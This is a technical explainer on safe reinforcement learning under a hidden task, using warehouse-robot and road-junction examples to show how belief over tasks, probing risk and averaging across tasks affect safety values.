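# Why a hidden task makes safe reinforcement learning harder

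## Safe reinforcement learning with a known task and with a hidden one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a program controlling a real or simulated machine, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds the constraint that the agent must not cause certain kinds of damage. Most methods train an agent for one task and judge its safety on that same task. The problem becomes harder when the agent has to work out, while it is already acting, which of several possible tasks it faces. An action that is harmless in one task may do damage in another, and the observation that would distinguish the tasks may come too late or be dangerous to obtain.

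For example, a robot that carries boxes down a warehouse aisle might earn reward for each delivery and have to avoid hitting the shelves. If it travels towards a shelf at 2 metres per second and can only brake, its stopping distance is $v^2/(2\mu g)$, where $v$ is the speed, $\mu$ the friction coefficient of the floor and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. This is about 0.34 metres on a dry floor with $\mu = 0.6$ and about 2 metres on a wet floor with $\mu = 0.1$. One metre from the shelf, the robot is therefore safe on the dry floor, but on the wet floor it can no longer avoid a crash.

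### The decision problem and its constraint

The standard description of such a problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states (here the robot's position and speed), a set of actions (accelerate, brake), a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ for the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R$ and a distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that assigns probabilities to the actions in each state, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

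$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Friction enters through $P$, so the dry floor and the wet floor are two different MDPs with the same states and actions.

The usual way to add safety is a cost function $C$, which has the same form as the reward but counts harm, and a limit $d$. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, write the resulting constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) as

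$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t C(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big] \le d.$$

The constraint limits the expected total cost, so individual runs can exceed the limit. Suppose the cost is 1 for every step on which the robot touches a shelf, the limit is 1, and there is no discounting. A ten-step run with one step of contact stays within the limit. So does a policy that avoids the shelves in nine runs out of ten but scrapes along one for all ten steps of the other run, since the average cost per run is still 1. Discounting loosens the constraint further. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision at step 200 adds only about 0.13 to the total.

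A state-wise constraint closes these gaps. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) defines it as requiring $C(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \le w$ for every transition that the policy produces. With $w = 0$, the ten-step run above fails at its fifth step, whatever happens in the other nine. In the paper's example, a robot holding a glass may release it only over a stable surface, and a good average over many glasses does not make up for dropping one.

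*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven formulations. Among the intermediate ones is the joint chance constraint, which limits the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. That probability cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so a CMDP that holds the expected, undiscounted number of collisions to 0.05 also holds the chance of any collision to at most 5%. The CMDP form is therefore lax mainly when its limit is high or its discounting is heavy. With a low limit and little discounting it can keep accidents rare, but it rules them out only if the limit is zero.

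### How the standard methods work on one task

Lagrangian methods turn the constraint into a price. The algorithm subtracts a penalty $\lambda (J_C(\pi) - d)$ from the reward objective and adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$ after each round of training:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\ \lambda_k + \alpha\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size. If the current policy averages three collisions against a limit of one, the price of a collision rises by $2\alpha$; once the average drops below the limit, the price falls again. Part of the appeal is convenience. As Wachi and colleagues point out, when reward and cost share a discount factor, the value of their weighted sum is the weighted sum of their values, so the machinery for ordinary reinforcement learning carries over.

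The drawback is that policies may violate the constraint until the penalty coefficient settles. Choosing a fixed coefficient in advance is also difficult. Achiam and colleagues tried this on a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower zone. With a coefficient of 1, the resulting policies violated the constraint heavily, and with a coefficient of 5, they never learned to earn any reward.

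Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the method that they proposed, aims to keep the intermediate policies near the limit as well. At each iteration the algorithm runs the current policy and records what happens. From those trajectories it estimates how a small change of policy would alter reward and cost. It then picks the change with the best estimated reward, subject to two conditions: the estimated cost must stay within $d$, and the new policy must stay inside a "trust region" around the old one. The trust region caps the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the two policies differ in the probabilities that they give to actions, at some small $\delta$. The true cost of the new policy can then exceed the limit by at most

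$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ measures how much the new policy's choice of a single action changes expected cost, in the state where that change is largest. This is a real guarantee but a loose one. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor in front of $\epsilon$ is about 1,400. The experimental results were better than the bound would suggest: on simulated robots of several shapes, CPO brought the constrained cost almost directly to its limit, while a Lagrangian method often over- or under-corrected.

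Both methods learn about cost by incurring it over many rounds in the environment where the policy will later operate. If the warehouse owner moves the trained robot from the dry floor to the wet one, the cost estimates no longer describe its situation and the bound no longer applies. Zhao and colleagues distinguish methods that are safe only after training has converged from methods that are safe throughout training. Safety after convergence is of little use to an agent that meets a new task each time it is switched on, because the agent is already in use while it learns about the task.

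A safety filter, also called a shield, leaves the learning algorithm unchanged. It checks each action the policy proposes and replaces any it classifies as unsafe. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) applies the idea to cars driven at their physical limits, where the filter must check steering and throttle commands in real time. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), the shield either comes before the learner and limits its choices to safe actions, or comes after the learner and replaces unsafe choices.

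A filter that looked only at the next instant would be of little use. The robot one metre from the shelf on a wet floor has broken no rule yet, and every action open to it ends in a crash. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls this the fundamental problem of safety-critical control: present actions that violate nothing can lead to states from which failure is unavoidable. Many filters deal with it through a control barrier function, a number $B(s)$ that is positive while the system still has a way to stay safe. The filter looks for the action closest to the proposed one for which the predicted next state satisfies

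$$B(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,B(s_t),$$

with $\eta$ between 0 and 1, so that the safety margin can shrink only gradually and never passes below zero. For the robot, a natural $B$ is the distance to the shelf minus the stopping distance. One metre away at 2 metres per second, it is about 0.66 on the dry floor and about −1.04 on the wet one.

That calculation uses the friction coefficient, so a filter set to the dry value will approve unsafe movements on a wet floor. More generally, such a filter is "only as trustworthy as the dynamics model used inside its barrier condition", according to *LBA-CBF* (2026), which proposes filters that adapt quickly. *When World Models Lie* (2026) notes that classical filters also assume a well-specified set of failures to avoid. Similar assumptions appear throughout the literature on state-wise safety. The methods that Zhao and colleagues tabulate rely variously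 on exact equations of motion, costs that are linear in the action, a simulator accurate enough to test actions in, or a learned model assumed to be perfect.

### What it means to know the task

All these methods work with a known task, but "known" covers three situations that are easy to confuse.

The designer may have given the agent a model. For a CMDP with finitely many states and a known transition function, linear programming finds an optimal policy without trial and error. A predictive filter also needs a model to make its predictions.

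An agent may also know its task only in the sense that it has trained on it for a long time. A policy trained with a Lagrangian method or CPO is an example. Its braking suits the floor it trained on, although the policy does not contain the friction coefficient.

Finally, an agent may have trained on many tasks and receive a label at test time that identifies the current one, such as a friction reading from a floor sensor. In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) make this distinction between methods that receive a physical parameter directly and methods that must infer it from past observations. They also note that established safe methods, including CPO and shielding, often assume fixed dynamics.

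An agent can have much of this knowledge and still face a hidden task. A robot could have exact models of the dry floor and the wet floor, and an optimal policy for each, but not know which floor it is on. One metre from the shelf, that one missing bit of information determines whether it crashes.

### A task that the agent must infer

Meta-reinforcement learning trains agents to adapt to new tasks. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as two nested loops. In the inner loop, the agent adapts to a single task using data it gathers there. The outer loop improves the adaptation procedure over a distribution of training tasks. Their example is a cooking robot that practises in many kitchens and can then quickly find its way around an unfamiliar one. Some applications allow the agent a few free episodes in which its reward does not count,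 and agents trained this way take more risks while exploring. A safety constraint removes much of this freedom, because hitting a shelf does the same damage in a free episode as in any other.

*Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (Li, Tang and Azizan, 2026) adds a state-wise constraint to this setting. Each task $z$ has its own transition function, reward function and constraint function $h_z$, and a state $s$ is safe in that task if $h_z(s) \ge 0$. Each episode has one task, drawn from a prior distribution $p(z)$ and fixed until the episode ends. The agent does not observe $z$, but it can use the states, rewards and constraint values it observes to form a belief $b_t(z)$, the probability of each task given the history up to time $t$.

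Bayes' rule governs how the belief changes. In the vocabulary of Zhou, Kyrki and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making*, it combines a prior (the belief before an observation) with a likelihood (the probability of that observation under each hypothesis) to give a posterior (the belief afterwards). For a hidden task it reads

$$b_{t+1}(z) = \frac{O_z(o_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\, b_t(z)}{\sum_{z'} O_{z'}(o_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\, b_t(z')},$$

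where $o_{t+1}$ is what the agent observes after its action and $O_z$ is the probability of that observation in task $z$. Say that one floor in ten is wet, so that the robot starts with a belief of 0.1 in "wet". It taps the brakes and a wheel slips, which happens half the time on a wet floor and one time in twenty on a dry one. The new belief in "wet" is $0.1 \times 0.5 / (0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.05)$, or about 0.53. A second slip takes it to about 0.92.

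The agent's policy does not appear in this formula. Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference*, show that, once the history is fixed, the posterior over tasks does not depend on the policy that produced it. But the policy does affect which history occurs. If the robot only rolls at a steady speed, and steady rolling looks the same on both floors, the two likelihoods are equal and the belief stays at 0.1. The robot has to brake to learn how well its brakes work on this floor. An action taken to learn which task is the true one is called a probe. A gentle tap on the brakes in an empty aisle carries little risk, but other probes carry more.

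The physical state and the belief together make up the information state $(s, b)$, which contains everything in the past that matters for choosing the next action. Two robots with the same position and speed, one with a belief of 0.05 in "wet" and the other with 0.92, are in different information states and should act differently. They also differ in their safety value, the highest probability of never violating the constraint from that state. Treating the information state as the state of a larger MDP gives the Bayes-adaptive MDP, in which nothing is hidden. A related formulation, the hidden-parameter MDP, assumes that the tasks differ only through some unobserved quantity in the dynamics, such as friction or gravity. Kwon and colleagues add a cost function to the hidden-parameter MDP.

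Updating the belief requires the probability of each observation in each possible task. Even with those probabilities, Humplik and colleagues note that the exact belief is intractable in all but the simplest cases. Working systems approximate it with a trained neural network. Humplik and colleagues train theirs using task labels, which it doesn't need at test time.

### How a hidden task differs from a hidden physical state

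A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a problem in which the agent cannot see the full state. A problem with a hidden task is a special case. In the formulation of Humplik and colleagues, the task is the only unobserved part of the state, and it never changes.

Evidence about a fixed task stays valid. The robot multiplies the likelihood of each observation into its belief, so a task that one observation has ruled out stays ruled out. For example, a robot that has established that the floor is wet can rely on this for the rest of the run. A forklift hidden behind a row of shelves is different because it moves. The robot can infer little about the forklift's current position from an observation made a minute ago, and its uncertainty grows again whenever it stops looking.

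This is the easier case, because the agent only has to get through its uncertainty about the task once, provided that the evidence comes in time and the task really stays fixed. *LBA-CBF* deals with sudden changes, such as a gust of wind or a new road surface. Its filter compares several candidate models by their prediction error over a short window of recent steps, so observations from before the change drop out. Dropping them would waste good evidence if the task were fixed, but it is necessary when the floor is wet only in patches, since friction then behaves more like the forklift.

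The two kinds of hiddenness can also occur together. If the robot knows neither the floor nor the forklift's location, a belief over floors is not enough, and the robot must also keep track of the forklift.

### Safe on average over tasks, or safe in each

A hidden task brings in an average that did not exist with a single task. Li and colleagues require the constraint to hold at all times with high probability "under the task distribution and the policy". The probability here covers the draw of the task as well as the chance events within it. If $\rho_z(\pi)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ ever violates the constraint in task $z$, then limiting the average means

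$$\sum_z p(z)\,\rho_z(\pi) \le \xi,$$

whereas safety in each task means $\rho_z(\pi) \le \xi$ for every $z$ separately. A policy that meets the second condition is a common safe policy, and it automatically meets the first. The reverse fails badly for rare tasks. A task of probability $p$ can have a violation probability as high as $\xi / p$ without breaking the average limit. With one wet floor in ten and a limit of 5%, the robot may crash on half of all wet floors. If only one floor in twenty-five is wet, it may crash on every one of them, and the average still comes out at 4%.

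An operator with a thousand robots in a thousand warehouses may care about the average across all of them. For people who work in a wet warehouse, the figure for wet warehouses is more useful.

Kwon and colleagues state their limit for each value of the hidden parameter, which is stricter than limiting the average over values, although the reward and cost objectives in their formulation do average over the parameter. However, the limit applies to the long-run average cost per step, and in an endless run a finite number of early accidents doesn't change that average. A robot that crashes ten times while inferring the friction, and never again, has a long-run cost rate of zero. The limit is therefore a weak safety criterion for the adaptation period, when not knowing the task causes harm, regardless of how the method performs in practice.

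### Which part of the task is hidden

Beck and colleagues describe meta-reinforcement learning tasks as commonly sharing states and actions but differing in reward, dynamics or starting states. In safe versions, the constraint may differ too. How much a hidden task matters for safety depends heavily on which of these varies.

If only the reward is hidden, safety is no harder than with a known task. Suppose a warehouse robot knows the floor and the shelves but not which bay it should deliver to. The destination does not affect which actions are safe in each state, so a safety filter built once for that warehouse works whatever the robot believes about the destination. The robot may waste time looking for the right bay, but it can do so without hitting anything.

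Hidden dynamics change which actions are safe, but the robot can still look for a policy that is safe on every floor it might be on. Driving slowly is one such policy. At just under 1 metre per second, the robot stops within half a metre even when $\mu = 0.1$, so it can take its time learning about the floor, although it gives up speed. The problem is more serious when no common safe policy is available, either because the robot is already moving fast when the episode begins or because the safe action in one possible task is the dangerous action in another.

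When the constraint is hidden, the difficulty of staying safe depends largely on what the agent can observe about it. In the formulation of Li and colleagues, the agent observes the value of $h_z$ at each state it visits, so it always knows whether it is currently safe. If that value falls smoothly as the agent approaches danger, the fall also warns it. If the agent instead receives only a pass or a fail, as when some shelves hold glass and the robot cannot tell which, its first direct evidence about the constraint may be the violation itself. Safely exploring a single unknown environment is difficult for much the same reason, and there too the solution depends on what the agent knows before its first step.

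## How safety depends on the agent's belief

A robot arrives at a junction where one road is safe and the other ends in a fatal drop. The two roads look alike, and the robot considers each equally likely to be safe. At each step, it must either take a road or probe by edging out onto loose ground for a better view. Each view correctly identifies the safe road with probability 0.8, independently of the other views. Each time the robot probes, the loose ground gives way and destroys it with probability 0.02. Once the robot is on the safe road, it stays safe.

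At the junction, the task is either "left safe" or "right safe". A robot that knows its task is certain to survive, while one that doesn't know survives with probability 0.894 at best. Deriving that figure requires computing the safety value from the robot's belief, and Li and colleagues provide a way to do this.

### Computing the safety value

Li and colleagues start from the first-violation time,

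$$\tau = \inf\{t \ge 0 : h_z(s_t) < 0\},$$

which is the first step $t$ at which the constraint function $h_z$ of the true task $z$ is negative in the current state $s_t$. If the run never violates the constraint, $\tau = \infty$. For a policy $\pi$, the safety value of an action $a$ in the information state $(s, b)$ is

$$Q^\pi(s, b, a) = \Pr(\tau = \infty \mid s, b, a, \pi),$$

the probability of never violating the constraint if the agent takes $a$ now and follows $\pi$ afterwards, with the task drawn from the belief $b$. $Q^*(s,b,a)$ is its highest value over all policies, and $V^*(s,b)$ is the safety value of the information state itself, with the best first action.

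Although these quantities concern an infinite future, one step of lookahead is enough to relate them. After each observation, the agent faces the same kind of problem again from a new information state. The Bellman equation expresses this:

$$Q^*(s,b,a) = g(s,b) \sum_{o} O(o \mid s,b,a)\, V^*(s', b'), \qquad V^*(s,b) = \max_a Q^*(s,b,a).$$

Here $g(s,b)$ is 1 if the current state is safe and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over the possible next observations, and $O(o \mid s,b,a) = \sum_z b(z)\,O_z(o \mid s,a)$ is the probability of observation $o$, averaged over the tasks. Each observation leads to a next state $s'$ and, through Bayes' rule, to a new belief $b'$. A violation sets the value to 0, whatever happens later.

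Although the agent doesn't know the task, $g$ is always exactly 0 or 1, because the agent observes the constraint value of each state it reaches and any task that would have given that state a different label drops out of the belief. The agent sees the label only on arrival, so at the junction the robot observes "unsafe" only as it falls. If it takes the left road with an even belief, half the time it observes "safe" and the value that follows is 1, and half the time it observes "unsafe" and the value is 0. The safety value of the action is therefore 0.5.

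The equation is a poor basis for learning, because its true solution is not its only one. Setting $V^* = 0$ everywhere also satisfies it, even in a problem with no dangers at all. Li and colleagues therefore introduce a safety discount factor $\gamma_h$ between 0 and 1:

$$Q^*_{\gamma_h}(s,b,a) = (1-\gamma_h)\,g(s,b) + \gamma_h\, g(s,b) \sum_o O(o \mid s,b,a)\, V^*_{\gamma_h}(s',b').$$

The added term excludes the all-zero solution. Each application of the equation to an estimate now multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma_h$, so repeated application converges to the same answer from any starting point. The discounted value is the probability that the episode would end without a violation if it stopped after each step with probability $1-\gamma_h$. For any fixed policy, it approaches the undiscounted value as $\gamma_h$ approaches 1.

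When $\gamma_h$ is below 1, the discounted value overestimates safety, since an episode that may end early leaves less time for things to go wrong. The error can be large. With $\gamma_h = 0.99$, a policy that is certain to cause a crash at step 200 scores $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or about 0.87. With $\gamma_h = 0.999$, it scores about 0.18. A safety filter based on this value therefore needs a horizon much longer than the time that dangers take to develop.

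An earlier paper, *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), also computed safety over physical state and belief together, for a self-driving car that meets someone who may be a pedestrian or a Segway rider. Its recursion assumes the worst action that the person could plausibly take, whereas Li and colleagues average over the possible outcomes. *Deception Game* therefore gives a guarantee instead of a probability. The guarantee holds even if the person deliberately acts ambiguously, as long as every action is consistent with a type that the car still considers plausible.

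### How often the robot should probe

At the junction, the agent survives with probability 0.5 if it guesses, and with probability $0.98 \times 0.8 = 0.784$ if it probes once and takes the road the probe indicates.

If the robot decides in advance to probe $n$ times and follow the majority, it survives with probability $0.98^n$ times the probability that the majority is right. This is highest with five probes, at $0.904 \times 0.942 = 0.852$, compared with $0.941 \times 0.896 = 0.843$ for three and $0.868 \times 0.967 = 0.839$ for seven. An even number doesn't help, because the extra answer can at most produce a tie.

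Fixing the number of probes in advance wastes some of them, though. After three identical answers out of five, the other two cannot change the majority, yet each carries a 2% risk. The robot does better if it decides after each answer whether to probe again. Every answer "left" multiplies the odds in favour of the left road by $0.8/0.2 = 4$, and every answer "right" divides them by 4. The belief therefore depends only on the lead $k$ of one answer over the other, and the probability that the leading road is safe is $4^k/(4^k+1)$.

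With a lead of three, this probability is $64/65$, or about 0.985. The robot should now stop, since another probe would cap its chance of survival at 0.98. To see whether it should probe up to that point, let $v_k$ be its chance of survival at lead $k$ if it does. Then $v_3 = 64/65$ and

$$v_0 = 0.98\,v_1,$$
$$v_1 = 0.98\,(0.68\,v_2 + 0.32\,v_0),$$
$$v_2 = 0.98\,\big(\tfrac{13}{17}\,v_3 + \tfrac{4}{17}\,v_1\big).$$

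The factor 0.98 is the chance of surviving the probe. When the belief is 0.8, the next answer agrees with the leading one with probability $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$. When the belief is $16/17$, that probability is $16/17 \times 0.8 + 1/17 \times 0.2 = 13/17$. Solving the three equations gives the values in the table.

| Lead | Belief in the leading road | Survival if the robot takes it now | Survival if it probes again | Safety value |
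|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.894 | 0.894 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.912 | 0.912 |
| 2 | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.948 | 0.948 |
| 3 | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.966 | 0.985 |

Probing is better at leads of 0, 1 and 2 but worse at 3, so the rule "probe until one answer leads by three" satisfies the Bellman equation. The equation defines the value of being on the safe road only in terms of itself, so it does not determine that value. The value must be 1 because the robot stays safe there for good. With that value fixed, the 0.98 acts like a discount factor and leaves only one solution at the junction, so the rule is optimal.

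The robot's position and the roads it faces are the same in all four rows, and only its belief differs. A safety filter that requires a 95% chance of survival should let the robot take the leading road at a lead of three but not at a smaller one. A filter that uses only the robot's position cannot distinguish these cases.

The adaptive rule improves the result from 0.852 to 0.894 by probing more when the answers conflict and less when they agree, so the robot picks the right road 98.5% of the time instead of 94.2%. The improvement doesn't come from using fewer probes, because the rule would use 4.85 on average if probing were harmless, nearly the same as the fixed five.

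### Why a hidden task cannot raise the safety value

The known-task figure of 1 is an upper bound on what the robot can achieve at the junction, and a similar bound holds in general. As before, $\rho_z(\pi)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$, now starting from state $s$, ever violates the constraint in task $z$. Under belief $b$, the policy stays safe with probability $\sum_z b(z)\,(1-\rho_z(\pi))$. Let $V^*_z(s)$ be the highest probability of staying safe when the agent knows that the task is $z$.

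An agent that knows the task could always ignore that knowledge and follow $\pi$ anyway. Hence $1-\rho_z(\pi) \le V^*_z(s)$ for every task. Averaging both sides over the belief gives

$$\sum_z b(z)\,(1-\rho_z(\pi)) \le \sum_z b(z)\,V^*_z(s).$$

This is true of every policy that does not know the task, including the best one, so

$$V^*(s,b) \le \sum_z b(z)\,V^*_z(s).$$

The difference between the two sides is the loss from not knowing the task. At the junction, with an even belief, it is $1 - 0.894 = 0.106$. Of 1,000 robots that follow the optimal rule, about 92 are destroyed while probing and another 14 take the wrong road.

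The proof also shows when the loss disappears. A policy's loss is a weighted sum of the shortfalls $V^*_z(s) - (1-\rho_z(\pi))$, none of which can be negative, so it is zero only if the shortfall is zero in every task with positive belief. With finitely many tasks, a hidden task therefore adds no danger exactly when, for any positive margin, some policy comes within that margin, in every one of them, of the best safety achievable when the task is known.

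Planners for partially observable problems use the same bound for reward. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) describes it as the MDP approximation, which solves the problem as if the state were visible and then averages the results over the belief. A tighter bound, QMDP, assumes that all uncertainty disappears after the next step. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) proves that the exact value never exceeds the QMDP bound, which never exceeds the MDP bound. For the robot at the junction, the exact value is 0.894, the QMDP bound is 0.98 and the MDP bound is 1.

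QMDP is quick to compute, but using it in place of the true value can be disastrous for safety. Suppose the robot could also wait at the junction, with a 1% risk of being destroyed at each step and without learning anything. QMDP assumes the task will be clear after one step whatever the robot does, so waiting scores 0.99 and probing only 0.98. A robot that follows these scores keeps waiting until something destroys it. *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (2025) gives a small example of the same fault, in which QMDP and a refined version of it both overestimate a true value of 0.5 and rank the wrong action highest. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) proves more generally that planners of this family are suboptimal whenever the information gained from some action is worth more than the reward lost by taking it.

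The opposite assumption, that the agent will never know more than it does now, underestimates safety. It gives the robot at the junction a value of 0.5. A filter that required an 80% chance of survival would then keep the robot from approaching the junction, although it could achieve 0.894. Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, criticizes safety filters as overly conservative when they treat uncertainty about other agents as static. A sound estimate has to account for what the agent will learn, how soon and at what risk.

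### Tasks that disagree about the safe action

The loss at the junction is possible because each task has a safe road but no road is safe in both. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) describes a similar trap for an agent that must always be able to return home. The agent considers two environments equally likely. From a certain state, the way back leads through a different place in each environment. The agent knows that a way back exists, but entering that state is still unsafe because the agent would not know which way to take.

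They warn against checking that each task has a safe policy without checking that the same policy is safe for all of them. This mistake replaces the correct expression, $\max_\pi \sum_z b(z)\,(1-\rho_z(\pi))$, with $\sum_z b(z)\max_\pi (1-\rho_z(\pi))$. At the junction, without the option to probe, the correct expression equals 0.5 and the incorrect one equals 1.

Another shortcut is to merge the tasks into a single model with averaged transition probabilities. Moldovan and Abbeel show that an unsafe policy can look safe in such a model. For example, an escape door might always open when pushed in one task and never open in the other. In the averaged model, each push succeeds half the time, so a robot that keeps pushing almost certainly gets out. In reality, if the first push fails, every later push will too. The error arises because the averaged model in effect draws a new task at every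 step, while the real task stays fixed. At the junction, the same error makes the robot look less safe than it is. In the averaged model, the probe indicates each road half the time regardless of which is safe, so it appears useless, and the estimated safety value falls from 0.894 to 0.5.

When the tasks require different actions and the agent has no evidence about which one it faces, the best behaviour depends on the criterion. Always going left and tossing a coin both give an average survival probability of 0.5, but a robot that always goes left is certain to survive in one task and never survives in the other, while the coin toss gives it an even chance in each. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (Raskin and Sankur, 2014) studies single strategies with guarantees in every environment, and gives an example in which only a random choice achieves a probability of 0.5 in both.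 Li and colleagues maximise the average instead, and find that deterministic actions always suffice.

A more common approach is to act as though the most likely task were the true one. At the junction, a robot that does this never probes, because it treats the task as already known. Hu and colleagues measured the effect in 1,000 simulated trials of their road-crossing problem. The car failed in 11% of trials when it planned for the type of person that currently seemed most likely. It never failed when it used a policy computed over its belief, and its average completion time rose only from 4.49 to 4.73 seconds. These figures apply when the simulated person behaves as the car's model assumes.

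### Evidence that costs risk

Disagreement between the tasks would do no lasting harm if the robot could find out without risk which one it faced. Most of the loss at the junction, 0.092 out of 0.106, comes from the probes. If probing were more dangerous, the robot would do less of it. At a risk of 37.5% per probe, probing once and then taking the indicated road gives $0.625 \times 0.8 = 0.5$, which is no better than guessing. Above that risk, the robot should not probe at all.

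The risk of probing makes the junction different from the tiger problem, a standard test case for planning with a hidden state. In that problem, an agent stands before two doors, one of which hides a tiger, and can listen before it opens one. *Convex Is Back* (2025) works out the extreme cases. The reward is −1 for listening, −100 for opening the tiger's door and 10 for opening the other door. If listening reveals nothing, the agent should listen forever, because opening a door at random gives an average reward of −45. The robot at the junction should instead choose a road at once if its probe reveals nothing, because repeated probing would eventually destroy it. If listening is perfectly accurate, the agent listens once and opens the right door. With a perfect probe, the robot also probes once and then takes the safe road, but its safety value is still only 0.98 because the probe itself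 can destroy it.

Information alone never makes an agent worse off in expectation. The proof in *Hindsight is Only 50/50* is that the agent can always ignore an observation and act as it would have otherwise. Any expected loss from a probe therefore comes from the physical action.

But that proof assumes that the agent interprets its observations correctly. Suppose the robot's view is right only 60% of the time, but its model still uses 80%. At a lead of three, the robot believes with probability 0.985 that the leading road is safe, when it is safe only 77% of the time. The robot also needs more probes to reach that lead, and its overall chance of survival drops from 0.894 to 0.659. Hu makes the same point about robots among people, where a policy that is safe with perfect information can fail catastrophically if its inference is wrong or late. In his simulated crossing, an adversarial pedestrian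 learned to move in ways that kept the car's belief close to uniform. He therefore proposes certifying and using the safety filter only in regions where he expects the inference to be reliable.

### Rare tasks that an average hides

Now suppose the left road is safe at 95 junctions out of 100. A robot that always goes left violates the constraint 5% of the time on average, but it is certain to violate it at any junction where the right road is the safe one. Even a robot that maximises its safety value gains almost nothing by avoiding this policy.

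| Policy | Survival if left is safe | Survival if right is safe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go left | 1 | 0 | 0.950 |
| Probe until either answer leads by three | 0.894 | 0.894 | 0.894 |
| Probe until "left" leads by one or "right" leads by five | 0.967 | 0.649 | 0.951 |

The last row shows the optimal policy under the new belief, computed from the same Bellman equation. It raises survival at the rare junctions from 0 to 0.649, but its average survival is only 0.1 percentage points higher than that of always going left. If the right road is safe at only 4 junctions in 100, the policy with the highest safety value never probes and never survives at a rare junction.

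One way to make the agent safer is to give more weight to bad outcomes. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, optimise the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. They apply CVaR to the total return, so it covers both uncertainty about the task and chance within it. They prove that it equals the expected return against an adversary who can make bad tasks and bad luck more likely, by a combined factor of at most $1/\alpha$. Giving more weight to bad outcomes suits their example of a taxi service, where journeys can be slightly or extremely late.

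The CVaR of survival does not help when the only outcomes are survival and destruction. If a policy fails with overall probability $q$, this CVaR is $1 - q/\alpha$, or 0 if $q$ exceeds $\alpha$, regardless of how the failures are spread over the tasks. At $\alpha = 0.1$, always going left scores 0.5 and probing to a lead of three scores 0. The earlier methods that Rigter and colleagues set out to improve on are better for this purpose. They average the outcome within each task and then optimise over the worst few per cent of tasks. Over the worst 5% of tasks, the three policies in the table score 0, 0.894 and 0.649.

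CVaR becomes more useful if the designer measures how close the agent comes to a violation, or how deep the violation is. Enwerem, Baras and Belta (2026), in *Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty*, treat an unknown physical parameter as fixed and maintain a belief about it. They let $M$ be the smallest safety margin along a planned trajectory, negative if the trajectory violates the constraint, and require

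$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\beta}(-M) \le 0.$$

Here $\beta$ is the confidence level, so $\beta = 0.95$ refers to the worst 5% of cases. The requirement implies that the trajectory stays safe with probability at least $\beta$ under the current belief. It is stricter than requiring that probability alone, because if a task the agent considers 5% likely is certain to cause a violation, it fills the whole tail and the plan fails. A plan can still pass when a less likely task causes a violation. For example, if a task with a belief of 1% leads to a violation 10 centimetres deep, and the remaining 4% of the tail has a safety margin of 3 centimetres, the average over the tail is on the safe side and the plan passes. The guarantee applies to the exact optimisation problem, which the sampling-based controller only approximates.

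Some methods explicitly ignore unlikely tasks. Hu and colleagues' car temporarily disregards any type of person to which it assigns a belief below 0.2. When the researchers let the simulated person act according to types with beliefs as low as 0.05, the failure rate of the belief-based policy rose from 0 to 3.3%. A robust policy that always guarded against every type still had no failures, but it took 6.26 seconds on average, compared with 4.81 for the belief-based policy.

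### When a hidden task adds no danger

That robust policy is an example of a common safe policy. Whenever one exists, the loss is zero, because the agent can follow it without knowing the task. If the junction had a third road, a long detour that was safe in both tasks, the robot's safety value would be 1 at every belief, and not knowing the task would only slow it down.

A policy that must be safe with certainty has to be safe in every task that the agent has not yet ruled out, however unlikely. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (2025) explains that a run that enters an unsafe state does so after finitely many steps and therefore has a positive probability. An agent with a belief of 0.999 in the left road must therefore still take the detour, however many noisy answers it has received. Deciding whether any policy is safe in all of these tasks may take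 a great deal of computation.

The loss can also be zero when the agent is in serious danger. For example, the warehouse robot may be one metre from a shelf and moving at 2 metres per second. Braking at once prevents a crash on a dry floor. On a wet floor the robot will crash whatever it does, but braking is still the best action. Knowing which floor it is on would therefore not help at that moment. It would have helped earlier, when the robot chose its speed, and a designer who measures the loss only at the moment of danger would miss that earlier effect of the hidden task.

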